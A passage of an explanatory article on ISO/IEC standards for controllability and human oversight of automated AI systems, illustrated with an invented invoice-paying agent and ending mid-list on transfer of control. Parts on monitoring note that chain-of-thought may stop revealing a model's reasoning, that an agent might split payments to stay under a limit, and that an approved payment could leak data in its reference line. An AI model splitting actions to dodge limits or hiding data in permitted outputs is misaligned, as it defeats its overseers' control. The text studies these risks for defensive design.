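# Controllability and human oversight of automated AI systems in international standards

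## What the standards mean by control and oversight

In AI standards, controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a person or another system intervene in what it is doing. Human oversight is broader and covers how people monitor and control an AI system, including the staff, procedures and authority they need. Both matter most for automated systems, which make predictions, recommendations or decisions with little human action at each step. International standards bodies took up both subjects in the early 2020s. The European Union's AI Act has since made human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal duty, and European standards bodies are drafting their own standard, prEN 18229-3, to accompany it.

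The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop international AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. The subcommittee has 49 participating national bodies and 26 observers, with 40 published projects and 61 active ones, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

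Suppose a company uses an AI agent, here called the invoice agent, to read incoming invoices, prepare the payments and send them to the bank. A clerk in the accounts department can watch it work and, in principle, stop it.

### The documents and their standing

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, which carry different weight. An international standard rests on agreement among ISO's member bodies, which are the national standards organisations. According to ISO's monthly list of work in progress (ISO, 2026), a committee draft first circulates for study within the technical committee. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text goes to the member bodies as a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of those voting. A final draft then needs the same level of approval in a confirming vote.

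A technical specification goes through a shorter approval process than a full standard. ISO uses this form for subjects still under technical development, when a full standard may come later but members cannot yet agree on one. Two thirds of the committee members who vote can approve it. Unlike a draft, it is a finished publication that companies can buy and follow. A late draft of ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), another SC 42 text, carries ISO's usual warning for early drafts that the text may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. Following any of these documents is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

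The main text on controllability is the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. The proposal dates from 11 August 2021 and the draft stage from 29 October 2023. ISO/IEC published the 34-page first edition on 10 April 2024.

Between proposal and publication, ISO/IEC weakened the wording on transfer of control and broadened the warning about harm. The proposal stated that designers "should" consider the exact points at which control can pass from the AI system to someone else. The published introduction replaces "should" with "can", which in ISO usage expresses a possibility, not a recommendation. This change may be editorial, since introductions to ISO documents carry no requirements. The proposal also warned of bad consequences when an AI system makes wrong decisions without outside intervention. The published text omits "wrong"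 and treats any decision or action without intervention, control or oversight as a possible source of unwanted consequences.

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, is meant to become a full international standard. Its stated scope is to extend TS 8200 and give guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems". SC 42's working group on trustworthiness has had the project since 21 August 2023. A ballot on the committee draft opened on 20 December 2024. The latest confirmed stage is the twelve-week ballot on the draft international standard, which opened on 24 November 2025. The German standards body DIN took public comments on the draft until 16 February 2026, and BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) presented the same text to British readers. In early December 2026 it was still unconfirmed whether the draft had passed, and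 with what changes, so anyone who relies on 42105 should treat it as a draft.

### Control, controller, controllability

ISO/IEC take their definition of "control" from systems engineering. To control a system is to monitor its output, compare it with the expected output, and take corrective action when the two do not match. Monitoring alone does not meet this definition, nor does intervening without making that comparison. Control in this sense also requires someone to know what output to expect. This is fairly easy for the invoice agent, because each payment should match an approved invoice and go to an account the company already knows. The expected output is much harder to specify for an AI system that drafts legal advice or proposes research ideas, so such a system is harder to control.

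A controller is an authorised human, or another external agent, that performs a control. An intruder who finds the invoice agent's stop command can interfere with the agent but is not a controller, because they are not authorised. The AI system is not its own controller either, because a controller must be external.

Controllability is then the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. SC 42 took this definition from ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI concepts and terminology. A system can be controllable even if nobody ever intervenes. The invoice agent, for example, remains just as controllable while the clerk is on holiday and nobody is controlling it.

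Clause 5.1 of TS 8200 gives two conditions under which a system can achieve controllability:

- The system can represent its states to a controller, for example through internal parameters or observable characteristics, in such a way that the controller can control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and this moves it from one state to another.

Neither is of much use without the other. If the invoice agent obeys a stop command at once but keeps no visible record of what it is doing, the clerk has no way of knowing when to stop it. If a dashboard lists every payment in preparation but the agent ignores all commands until its queue is empty, the clerk can only watch the payments go out.

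The words "in such a way that the controller can control it" make the condition depend partly on who the controller is. A printout of a neural network's billions of numerical weights represents its internal parameters, but the clerk could not use it to control the system. A log file may be enough for an engineer but not for the clerk.

"Controllability" has a stricter meaning in control theory. Following Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960, control theorists call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time, and observable if its outputs over a period are enough to reconstruct its internal state. ISO/IEC use "controllability" for something like both properties but require much less. The controller must be able to intervene, but need not be able to bring about every state. Clause 5.1 also sets no deadline for an instruction to take effect,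 so an invoice agent that accepts the stop command and carries it out an hour later would satisfy the bare wording of the two conditions.

### Why the controller may be a machine

ISO/IEC regard an AI system with controllability functions as a "system of systems", in which one system realises AI and another realises controllability. They count the controllability system as an external agent, so a built-in stop function can fit the definition of a controller as external, even though it is part of the product it stops.

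In the invoice agent, the language model that reads invoices and proposes payments would be the system realising AI. A separate module might record each step, refuse any payment above a ceiling, and pass on the clerk's stop command. The company buys the two as one product, and on ISO/IEC's account the module still stands outside the model. A designer who takes this seriously has a reason to build the stop command into the module. If the command were only a line of text for the model to read and act on, the model would in effect be controlling itself. (Whether a model would act on it is a question for research on corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and shutdown.)

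The controller may be a person or a software module. ISO/IEC state in their introduction that they describe the features of control without presupposing "who or what is in charge of the controlling", and the 2021 proposal already included the phrase "a human or another external agent". In clause 5.1, they also allow an external agent to work out its control logic through reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and reward, so one learned system may control another.

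This openness makes practical sense because some automated systems work too fast for any human to supervise. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which engineers control reliably with automatic limits that they define in advance. An invoice agent that sends hundreds of payments a minute would need similar limits.

A learned controller may be as hard to explain as the system it controls. One could treat the controller as another AI system and give it its own controller, but ISO/IEC do not specify in clause 5.1 where that chain should end. Human oversight requires the chain to reach a person, and the definition of controllability does not guarantee that it will.

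### Levels of automation

ISO/IEC 22989 sorts systems into seven levels by how much they do without help, which is separate from whether anyone can intervene in them. Systems below the highest level are "heteronomous", meaning that something outside them governs them.

| Level | Division of work | An invented invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | The clerk types in every payment |
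| Assistance | The system assists an operator | Software reads the invoice and suggests an amount |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run automatically; an external agent keeps control | The agent prepares payments and the clerk releases each one |
| Conditional automation | The system carries out a specific task over time; an external agent stands ready to take over | The agent pays routine invoices while the clerk is on call |
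| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention | The agent handles all domestic payments alone |
| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention | The agent handles all payments alone |
| Autonomy | The system can change its domain of use or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight | The agent decides to invest the company's spare cash |

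A fully automated system does its job without intervention, but people may still be able to intervene. An invoice agent that handles all payments alone may have an excellent stop function, while a tool that only fills in forms may have none. The introduction to TS 8200 somewhat blurs the difference between whether a system needs intervention and whether it allows it, because it refers to the degree of "external control or controllability" as if it were a single quantity. Clause 5.1 is clearer that controllability is important at every level of automation, so that an external agent can ensure the system behaves as expected and prevent unwanted outcomes.

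Manheim and Homewood report several objections to scales of this kind that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo reviewed in 2024: the human loses track of the situation, the context changes, or trust in the system is misplaced. Manheim and Homewood trace most of these to one flaw. The scales are based on a loop in which someone observes, orients, decides and acts (a model from the American military strategist John Boyd), and they classify systems by who decides and who acts. They give little attention to orientation, which means making sense of what one observes, although Boyd located nearly all the complexity there. The criticism applies especially well to the row for conditional automation, since a clerk "on call" may have the authority and the button but not understand what the agent has been doing for the past three hours.

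### Other things called control

The same family of committees also uses "control" in other senses, and ISO/IEC spend much of clause 5.1 distinguishing them. Someone who reads that an AI product has "controls" could easily confuse these senses.

In ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, user controllability is part of usability. That standard emphasizes the interface through which a controller exercises control, while TS 8200 emphasizes the functions that make control possible. If an invoice agent has a working stop function three menus deep, where a clerk cannot find it in a hurry, it does well by TS 8200's definition but badly on usability.

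ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, uses "control" to mean an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. A company rule that only two named employees may approve new suppliers is a control in this sense, even if the invoice agent has no stop function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety, uses the word in two senses. One is the management sense of controlling risk through a repeated cycle of assessing and reducing it. The other, which TS 8200 shares, is the control of equipment.

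Two other documents agree with TS 8200. ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthiness, does not define controllability, but describes it as helping to establish trust and says developers achieve it by giving an operator a way to take over. ISO/IEC 23053, on machine learning systems, uses "control" in the same sense and is the source of the idea of control through reinforcement learning.

### Whether oversight depends on control

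ISO/IEC call controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight", reasoning that the interface between human and machine would not be technically feasible without it. It is hard to dispute that live supervision requires controllability. If the invoice agent cannot show its state or take instructions, the clerk cannot stop a wrong payment, regardless of training or authority.

TS 8200 does not set out everything that human oversight requires, and later publications have described what else is needed. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement, and that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.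 Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, proposes controllability, authority and contestability as three tests of human involvement. He warns that if any of them is missing, the human in the loop can hide the fact that the machine is deciding. TS 8200 addresses controllability but says little about authority or contestability.

Manheim and Homewood define control and oversight differently. They criticize laws and standards for using the two terms interchangeably, and they take their distinction from research on company boards. In that research, control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight is watching what others do without doing it oneself. Applied to AI, control covers operational and technical measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at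 the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. They call the two together supervision.

For the invoice agent, the payment ceiling is control, and so is the clerk's required approval of each transfer. The auditor who reviews last quarter's payments performs oversight, as does the board that decides whether to keep the agent. The scope of ISO/IEC 42105 describes human oversight as human control and monitoring, so the clerk's approval is oversight for SC 42, although it is control for Manheim and Homewood.

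The claim that oversight requires a controllable system is close to a truism if oversight includes control by definition. Under Manheim and Homewood's narrower terms, it can be partly false. They agree that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately requires control. An alarm about unusual payments, for example, helps only if someone can then block them. Other kinds of oversight do not require any way to intervene in the agent while it runs. The auditor can find last quarter's errors, a court can impose liability, and the company can report the incident so that others learn from it.

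Control and oversight are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood also speak of "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time and may step in, and this is hard to distinguish from control during operation. They partly acknowledge the problem, noting that a factory line with a human quality inspector can count as an automated system plus an overseer, or as one larger system with a human inside its control loop. They leave that choice to management, but insist that the organisation state which risk each measure addresses and how the measure could fail. That requirement seems right, and more useful than the labels. For ISO/IEC's two-part system, it would mean judging the model and its control module together, wherever the designer has drawn the line between them.

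Manheim and Homewood also argue that some deployments allow no meaningful supervision at all. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who judges on the spot. Predefined limits can suffice alone where engineers can formalise every relevant situation, as they do for fuel injection, but not for a general system whose context changes and whose range of action is open. A person judging on the spot must understand the system and be able to act before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood doubt that this works when, for example, a language model rewrites code in a complex system, because often even the developers do not know what a change will do. People can still catch some errors there by testing, but not by watching the changes go by. The remaining option is review after the event, which helps the victims only if the reviewers notice the failure and can undo it.

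The invoice agent is fairly easy to supervise, because payments can wait for approval and banks sometimes catch a fraudulent transfer in time to reverse it. Even so, some errors get through at each step of supervision. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision, the product of the coverage, detection and remediation rates. If the company's reviewers look at 80% of payments, spot half of the wrong ones among them and recover the money in half of those cases (invented figures), the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so one wrong payment in five is corrected.

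Their argument is conceptual and relies on examples rather than measurements, so it shows that supervision can be impossible but not how often it is. They grant that some uses, such as a text adventure game, hardly need supervision. But they sensibly put the burden of proof on whoever develops or deploys a system, who must show that its supervision is sufficient for a given risk. Pointing to a human in the loop is not enough. They doubt that control and oversight are a workable answer for frontier systems, which may pose risks that nobody has thought of.

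The two documents are in tension over the role of understanding. ISO/IEC recommend controllability particularly for AI systems whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or verify, as a partial substitute for understanding. Manheim and Homewood regard understanding as a condition of oversight, since people cannot detect failures in what they do not understand. How far these positions can be reconciled depends on the intervention. The clerk can freeze all payments to unfamiliar accounts without knowing why the model proposed them, but has to know what the correct payment would have been to notice an error in a payment to a familiar account. Even a good stop function does not provide that knowledge.

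## Defining the system's states and control points

To stop the invoice agent at the right moment, the clerk has to know what stage its work has reached and have a way to act on it. Designers therefore name the system's stages early on and build in places where a controller can act. ISO/IEC call these system states and control points. Defining them lets an engineer meet the two conditions of controllability, which are that the system shows its state and that it carries out instructions.

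### What counts as a state

A system state is a stage of operation, which internal parameters and observable characteristics represent. Running software passes through a vast number of slightly different internal conditions, so designers group them under a few names. A thermostat may register any temperature between 5 and 35 degrees, yet its owner cares about only two states, heating and off. ISO/IEC describe this as a mapping from a continuous parameter space to a discrete state space. They make four recommendations for it:

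- Every state means something in the system's business logic.
- A state lasts long enough for people to test it and carry out operations on it.
- Qualified people can observe it by technical means, such as logs, debugging tools and breakpoints (places where a programmer halts the software to inspect it).
- A defined set of operations can bring the system into it.

"Awaiting approval" is a good state for the invoice agent because it meets all four criteria. "Judging whether the invoice is genuine" matters to the business, but it is a poor state because it may last a fraction of a second and leave nothing in the log, and testers cannot put the agent into it on purpose.

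Designers can then sort the states in several ways. ISO/IEC distinguish safe states from unsafe ones and, separately, whether the system is operating as specified. Their example is a system that evaluates credit applications and wrongly blocks a loan because it has mispredicted the repayment risk. The system has failed, but it need not be in an unsafe state. It is more worrying when a system operates as specified but is unsafe. For example, an invoice agent may be working as specified when it pays a well-forged invoice and sends money to a thief.

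Under the ISO/IEC rule, uncertain states count as unsafe. Suppose the invoice agent sends a payment order and the connection to the bank drops before confirmation arrives, so the company can't tell whether the money has left its account. If the designers treated this state as harmless and let the agent send the order again, the company could pay twice. Under the rule, the state stays unsafe until someone has checked the account.

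The definition of a safe state is harder to apply. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The invoice agent has no safe states under a literal reading, because even an idle agent will eventually prepare a payment, and some payments will be wrong.

Supervisory control theory offers a more workable reading. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) summarises Ramadge and Wonham's framework, in which engineers describe a system by its events and a supervisor can disable only the controllable ones. One could call a state safe if no sequence of uncontrollable events leads from it to harm. "Awaiting approval" is safe because the clerk can refuse the next step, while "Paying" is unsafe because the transfer goes through without further permission once the bank has the order.

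Similarly, *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) finds that an agent can deploy software safely only if there is a step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has begun. Otherwise the release could go live after an incident has frozen all releases. A two-phase rollout provides such a step. The invoice agent's designers could do the same by submitting payments in the morning for execution in the afternoon and allowing cancellation in between.

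### The invoice agent as a finite state machine

A finite state machine is a model with a limited number of states and a set of transitions between them. The invoice agent needs five states if it handles one payment at a time.

| State | What the agent is doing | What the clerk can see | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Waiting for invoices | An empty queue | An invoice arrives |
| Preparing | Reading the invoice and drafting the payment | The invoice and the draft so far | The draft is complete |
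| Awaiting approval | Holding the finished draft | Amount, account and supplier | The clerk approves or rejects |
| Paying | Sending the order and waiting for the bank | The order number and the time | The bank confirms |
| Suspended | Starting nothing new | Who suspended it, when and why | An authorised person restarts it |

A pause command leads to "suspended" from each of the other four states, although it cannot recall an order that the bank already has.

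ISO/IEC distinguish three triggers for a transition: a controller's instruction, such as the clerk's pause command; a condition inside the system, such as the completed draft; and an external event that forces the change, such as a bank blocking the account. They also distinguish necessary conditions from sufficient ones. Approval should be necessary for a payment but not sufficient, since the payment also has to fall below the limit. The pause command should be sufficient by itself, because a pause that works only when the queue is empty would be of little use.

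If a system does not reach the expected state, ISO/IEC suggest that it can return to the original one and either try again or stay there. That is sensible for most transitions but dangerous for a stop command. If the agent fails to reach "suspended" and returns to "paying", it continues doing what the clerk wanted to prevent. A successful transition may also have effects that no later transition can undo, a problem that ISO/IEC raise for manufacturing and materials processing. The same problem arises when money is transferred to a foreign account that somebody empties within the hour.

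The table becomes unwieldy when the agent handles several payments at once. Ten payments that can each be in any of five states have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible combinations. Gu and Zhu use a Petri net, a diagram in which marks sit in places and actions move, consume or create them. The ten payments become marks and the five states become places. If it does not matter which payment is which, there are only 1,001 ways to spread the marks over the places.

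Petri nets can also count permissions. In Gu and Zhu's system, each approval is a token, and an action that needs approval, such as a payment, uses one up. The net's structure therefore ensures that payments never outnumber approvals, however many approvals there are, whereas a finite state machine needs an upper limit fixed in advance.

Any of these models can run as an open or a closed loop. In a closed loop, the system's output feeds back into its input, as in an air conditioner that compares the current temperature with the target. An open loop has no such feedback, as in a television that responds to the remote control regardless of what happened before. The invoice agent's fixed payment limit works as an open loop. Adding a rule that suspends the agent when the day's payments exceed the usual total would make it a closed loop.

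ISO/IEC do not treat open-loop and closed-loop systems separately. This is slightly odd, because they define control as comparing actual output with expected output and correcting the difference, which is a closed loop. The most likely explanation is that the controller can close the loop when the system does not. For example, a clerk who reads an agent's log and presses "pause" supplies the feedback that the agent lacks.

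### Kalman's tests

Control theory has an exact test for whether a controller's inputs can steer a system. Rudolf Kalman set out the theory in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), which nLab's *controllability and observability*, an entry in a mathematics wiki, lists as the founding paper. For a linear system that moves in steps, the model is

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), y(k) = Cx(k)

Here x(k) is a list of n numbers that describes the system at step k, u(k) is the controller's input and y(k) is the measured output. The matrix A describes how the system develops without input, B how the input affects the state, and C how the output depends on the state. "State" means more here than it does for ISO/IEC, because anyone who knows x(k) and all later inputs can calculate all later states and outputs, whereas the state "paying" does not include the amount.

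After n steps the system's state is Aⁿx(0), which it would have reached without inputs, plus the effect of the inputs, Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0). The inputs can therefore shift the state only along the directions B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B, and further steps add no new ones. These directions are the columns of the controllability matrix. The system is controllable, meaning that inputs can take it from any state to any other, exactly when this matrix has rank n, or n linearly independent columns.

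The test for observability is the mirror image. With the inputs at zero, the first n outputs are Cx(0), CAx(0), …, CAⁿ⁻¹x(0). They give equations for the n unknown numbers in x(0), and these have a single solution exactly when the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. (Known inputs other than zero change nothing, because one can subtract their effect.)

Take a system with two state variables:

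```
A = | 0.9   0  |      B = | 1 |      C = | 1   1 |
    |  0   1.1 |          | 0 |

Controllability matrix        Observability matrix
| B  AB | = | 1   0.9 |       | C  |   |  1    1  |
            | 0    0  |       | CA | = | 0.9  1.1 |
rank 1                        determinant 0.2, rank 2
```

The first variable, x₁, shrinks by a tenth at each step and responds to the input. The second, x₂, grows by a tenth at each step, and the input does not affect it. The lower row of the controllability matrix is all zeros, so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. The observability matrix has full rank, so anyone who sees the outputs can work out both variables.

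Suppose the system starts at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 with no input. The output is 4, then 3.8 one step later. From the two equations, x₂(0) = (3.8 − 0.9 × 4) / 0.2 = 1, so after two readings an observer knows that a growing component exists and how large it is. Someone who only watches the output would be misled, because it falls to about 3.37 at step 6 before rising to 7.09 at step 20. Inputs could hold the output down by pushing x₁ below zero, but they could not stop x₂ from growing.

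LibreTexts' *Modal Aspects* gives a second method, which checks the growing component directly. A system is unreachable if some left eigenvector w of A (a row vector that A only scales, so wA = λw) gives wB = 0. Here w = (0, 1) meets this condition, with λ = 1.1.

Changing C to (1, 0) would make the output show only the shrinking variable, so nobody could detect the growth in the other. Gilbert (1963) describes such hidden parts as modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available outputs. Changing B to (1, 1) would let the input reach both variables and give the controllability matrix full rank. Inputs of 6.1 and then −7.92 would then bring the system from (3, 1) to exactly (0, 0) in two steps, but it would pass through (8.8, 7.2), which is much further from zero than its starting point. Kalman's test does not detect a dangerous route like this, because it checks only whether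 the system can reach the target state.

The test can also be too strict. If the two growth rates were swapped, the input would reach the growing variable but not the shrinking one. The system would still fail the test, even though the unreachable variable would decay on its own. Control engineers use a weaker property here, stabilisability, which requires only that whatever the input cannot reach decays on its own. Stabilisability is often more relevant to safety.

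### What the specification keeps of this idea

Like Kalman, ISO/IEC pair observation with action. Kalman's test covers every state, but ISO/IEC ask only that the system can reach a finite set of target states that stakeholders find acceptable. They give no equation or rank to calculate. Observation can include inspecting the system's internals with a debugger, whereas Kalman's observer has only the outputs. ISO/IEC also consider side effects, cost, and whether the controller has authority, which the rank test leaves out.

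These choices are reasonable because nobody can write down A, B and C for a company's payment process. For a five-state machine, a simple check can replace the rank test. The machine passes if an arrow from each state leads to "suspended", as is the case for the invoice agent.

But this check misses whatever the diagram leaves out. For example, the agent might keep its own list of suppliers' account numbers and copy old entries when it makes new ones, so that wrong entries multiply. The list would behave like x₂. It would grow in every state, the pause command would not correct it, and none of the five states would represent it. The designers would have to notice the list and add a display of it and a command to correct it.

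### Control points and spans of control

A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control. It can be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. ISO/IEC accept both facilities that designers built for control and ordinary functions that also allow it, and the invoice agent has both kinds.

| Control point | Effect | When it helps | Main drawback |
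|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent starts no new work | Something looks wrong but nobody knows what | All suppliers wait |
| Reject a payment | One payment is dropped | The clerk sees a specific error | It works only while the payment awaits approval |
| Lower the payment limit | Larger payments stop | The agent seems unreliable but useful | Small errors continue |
| Revoke bank credentials | The bank refuses further orders | The agent ignores commands | Payments stop until the bank issues new credentials |

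Pausing and rejecting are there for control. The agent needs credentials to pay, and revoking them is an ordinary security function that the company can also use to stop the agent. Revocation takes effect at the bank, so it works even if the agent no longer carries out instructions. Whether it counts as a control point of the agent depends on whether the designers treat the bank connection as part of the system's interface, but they should probably list it either way.

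Controllers also need to observe the system. Under TS 8200, a controller can request parameter values, receive signals that the system sends, or watch its physical behaviour. The clerk can open the payment queue, wait for an alert, or read the bank statement. Only the bank statement is independent of the agent's own records, so it is the best check when the clerk suspects that those records are wrong.

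A span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. The span for correcting one mistaken payment is "reject" alone, while the span for containing a suspected break-in is "pause" and "revoke bank credentials". Under ISO/IEC's definition, control is effective only if it uses the correct span, works as intended and has acceptable side effects. A clerk who revokes the credentials over a typing error uses a working control point from the wrong span and stops all payments. In a system with dozens of control points, writing the spans down in advance would spare a hurried controller from working them out.

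### Several controllers at once

The clerk may not be the only controller. A treasurer might set the payment limit, a security officer might have the power to revoke credentials, and an automatic module might pause the agent when it detects unusual activity. ISO/IEC devote clause 6.11 to collaborative control but do not include the term in their list of definitions.

Problems arise when controllers act on the same thing without knowing about each other. Gu and Zhu give the example of two agents that hold one lock, meaning both use a resource only one may use at a time. For the invoice agent, two clerks might open the same payment, one to approve it and the other to reject it. Or the security officer might pause the agent because of a suspected intrusion, and a clerk who sees only that it has stopped might restart it.

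Three rules would prevent most of these conflicts. If two instructions clash, the agent follows the more cautious one. Only the person who suspended the agent, or someone senior to them, can restart it. Each approval or rejection is an atomic operation, which ISO/IEC define as one that the system performs either in full or not at all, so the second clerk to press a button finds the payment already decided.

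A drawback of the first rule is that if anyone can stop the agent but few can restart it, one nervous controller or badly tuned module can hold up every payment in the company.

### The cost of control

ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources that control uses up, such as time, energy and material, plus its external effects. For the invoice agent, the largest item is the clerk's time. Late payment is an external effect because suppliers bear part of the burden.

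Whether the clerk should approve every payment or only large ones depends on how these costs compare with the losses that approval prevents. All the figures in the following calculation are invented:

- The agent makes 1,000 payments a month, of which 950 are small (€400 on average) and 50 are large (€20,000 on average).
- One payment in a hundred is wrong, whatever its size.
- The company never recovers half the value of a wrong payment that goes out, so it loses €200 on a small one and €10,000 on a large one.
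- A review takes three minutes and costs €2 of the clerk's time.
- The clerk notices 70% of the wrong payments under review.

Without any approval, the company expects to lose 9.5 × €200 = €1,900 a month on small payments and 0.5 × €10,000 = €5,000 on large ones, or €6,900 in all. The first total below adds the cost of the clerk's time to the remaining losses. The second total uses much lower detection rates, explained below the table.

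| Policy | Clerk's time | Remaining losses at 70% detection | Total at 70% | Total at low detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | €0 | €6,900 | €6,900 | €6,900 |
| Approve every payment | €2,000 | €2,070 | €4,070 | €8,555 |
| Approve only large payments | €100 | €3,400 | €3,500 | €6,150 |

If reviewers catch 70% of errors, requiring approval only for large payments is the cheapest option. A review is worth its cost when the error rate times the loss times the detection rate is more than €2. This comes to 0.01 × €200 × 0.7 = €1.40 for the average small payment and €70 for a large one. The break-even point is a payment of about €570. Reviewing all small payments would be worth the cost if the agent made errors in more than about 1.4% of them.

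The 70% is the weakest assumption, because people who approve hundreds of similar items stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and approved or refused its actions. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

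The last column of the table assumes a detection rate of 17% for a clerk who sees only the large payments and 5% for one who sees everything. Approving every payment then costs more than approving none. Accounts clerks may well do better than testers who had no stake in the code, so these totals are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But reviewing every payment can fail under milder assumptions too. If it lowers the clerk's detection rate from 70% to below about 51%, it loses more money than checking only the large payments, even if the clerk's time is free.

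The calculation has two gaps, which are reasons to check some small payments as well. It treats errors as independent, but an agent that misreads one supplier's new invoice layout will misread all of that supplier's invoices. It also leaves out the possibility that a fraudster learns the threshold and stays just below it. Checking a random sample of small payments and capping each supplier's monthly total would address both gaps with little extra work.

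### How often users let agents act without approval

The best data on how users approve AI agents' actions covers programming agents and comes mostly from the companies that make them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Many users also appear to prefer not to see these requests at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands.

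Claude Code users seem to rely more on full automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users use it in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the share is over 40% among users with 750 or more sessions.

Users reject 39% of the agent's whole plans, against 3% of its single requests. This difference fits the first recommendation for states, that each should mean something in the business logic, although plans may simply be more open to disagreement than routine commands. A developer is more likely to have an opinion about a plan to rewrite the login page than about one of many routine file operations. For the invoice agent, this favours asking the clerk to approve the prepared payment, with its invoice attached, rather than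 each step of reading, matching and drafting.

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking for approval by default in new sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier, itself a learned controller, now reviews each action and blocks those it rates as risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic ran that comparison on its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

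### Why language-model agents are hard to divide into states

As a language model works, the text it has read and written changes. Its parameters stay fixed, and it has no stages such as "preparing" or "paying". *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats the text as the state and the user's prompts as the control inputs. A "readout map" then turns the text into something measurable, such as its length or formality. A model is controllable over a range of values if prompts can produce every value in the range from any starting text. The relaxed version tested in the paper requires this for at least 90% of starting texts.

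Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models to write stories at a requested level of formality between 0 and 1, and told the model after each attempt how far off it was. Without worked examples in the prompt, none became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, two did, but they often overshot the target even though the feedback included both the requested and actual values. Larger models did better, but even the largest tested, at 14 billion parameters, missed the target by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Cheng and colleagues call controllability "fragile" and dependent on the model and the task. The method applies to any model, but those tested are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

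It also indicates roughly how much testing a state requires. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with N possible categories of result, a tester needs at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) samples (and no fewer than N) to be sure, with probability 1 − δ, of having seen every category that occurs with probability p or more. With two categories, safe and unsafe, and 95% confidence, finding an unsafe result that occurs once in a hundred attempts takes 368 samples, and finding one that occurs once in ten thousand takes about 36,900. The guarantee no longer holds if the prompts change.

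ISO/IEC acknowledge that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Since uncertain states count as unsafe, designers of such a system can hardly claim to have listed all its unsafe states. They can still define the states they know and suspend the system when it appears to be in none of them.

That depends on someone being able to see what the system is doing. For language-model agents, one useful way to do this has been to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to better base models, which can do more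 reasoning without writing it down, and predicts that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models improve. A state such as "considering whether to split this payment to stay under the limit" may therefore leave no trace for the clerk to find.

The most practical approach so far is to define the states outside the model. Gu and Zhu keep the record of approvals, budgets and completed actions in the software that carries out the model's requests. The model can propose anything, but the software rejects any proposal whose necessary approval is missing or already used, however persuasive the text. All five states of the invoice agent can be defined this way, since a separate module can identify from the agent's actions alone whether it is preparing, waiting or paying.

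Gu and Zhu's guarantee holds only if the record matches what happens and no action bypasses the software. It also concerns the order and number of actions more than their content. They point out that a permitted action can still leak a secret in the details it carries. For example, an approved payment of the right amount, sent at the right time, could carry confidential data in its reference line while every entry in the state table looked normal.

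## Handing control from machine to human and back

After a company defines its system's control points, it still has to decide who holds each one at any given moment. An automatic module might usually approve the invoice agent's small payments but hand approval to the clerk when something looks odd. ISO/IEC call this change of controller a transfer of control. The clerk engages control by taking over a set of control points, and the module disengages by releasing them.

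### The steps of a transfer

Suppose a long-standing supplier's bank account changes on forty invoices in one morning. Handing these payments to the clerk takes five steps:

1. Trigger: the module detects the change, which is outside what it may approve.
2. Alert: it sends the clerk the supplier's name and the old and new account numbers.
3. Confirmation: the clerk accepts the job.
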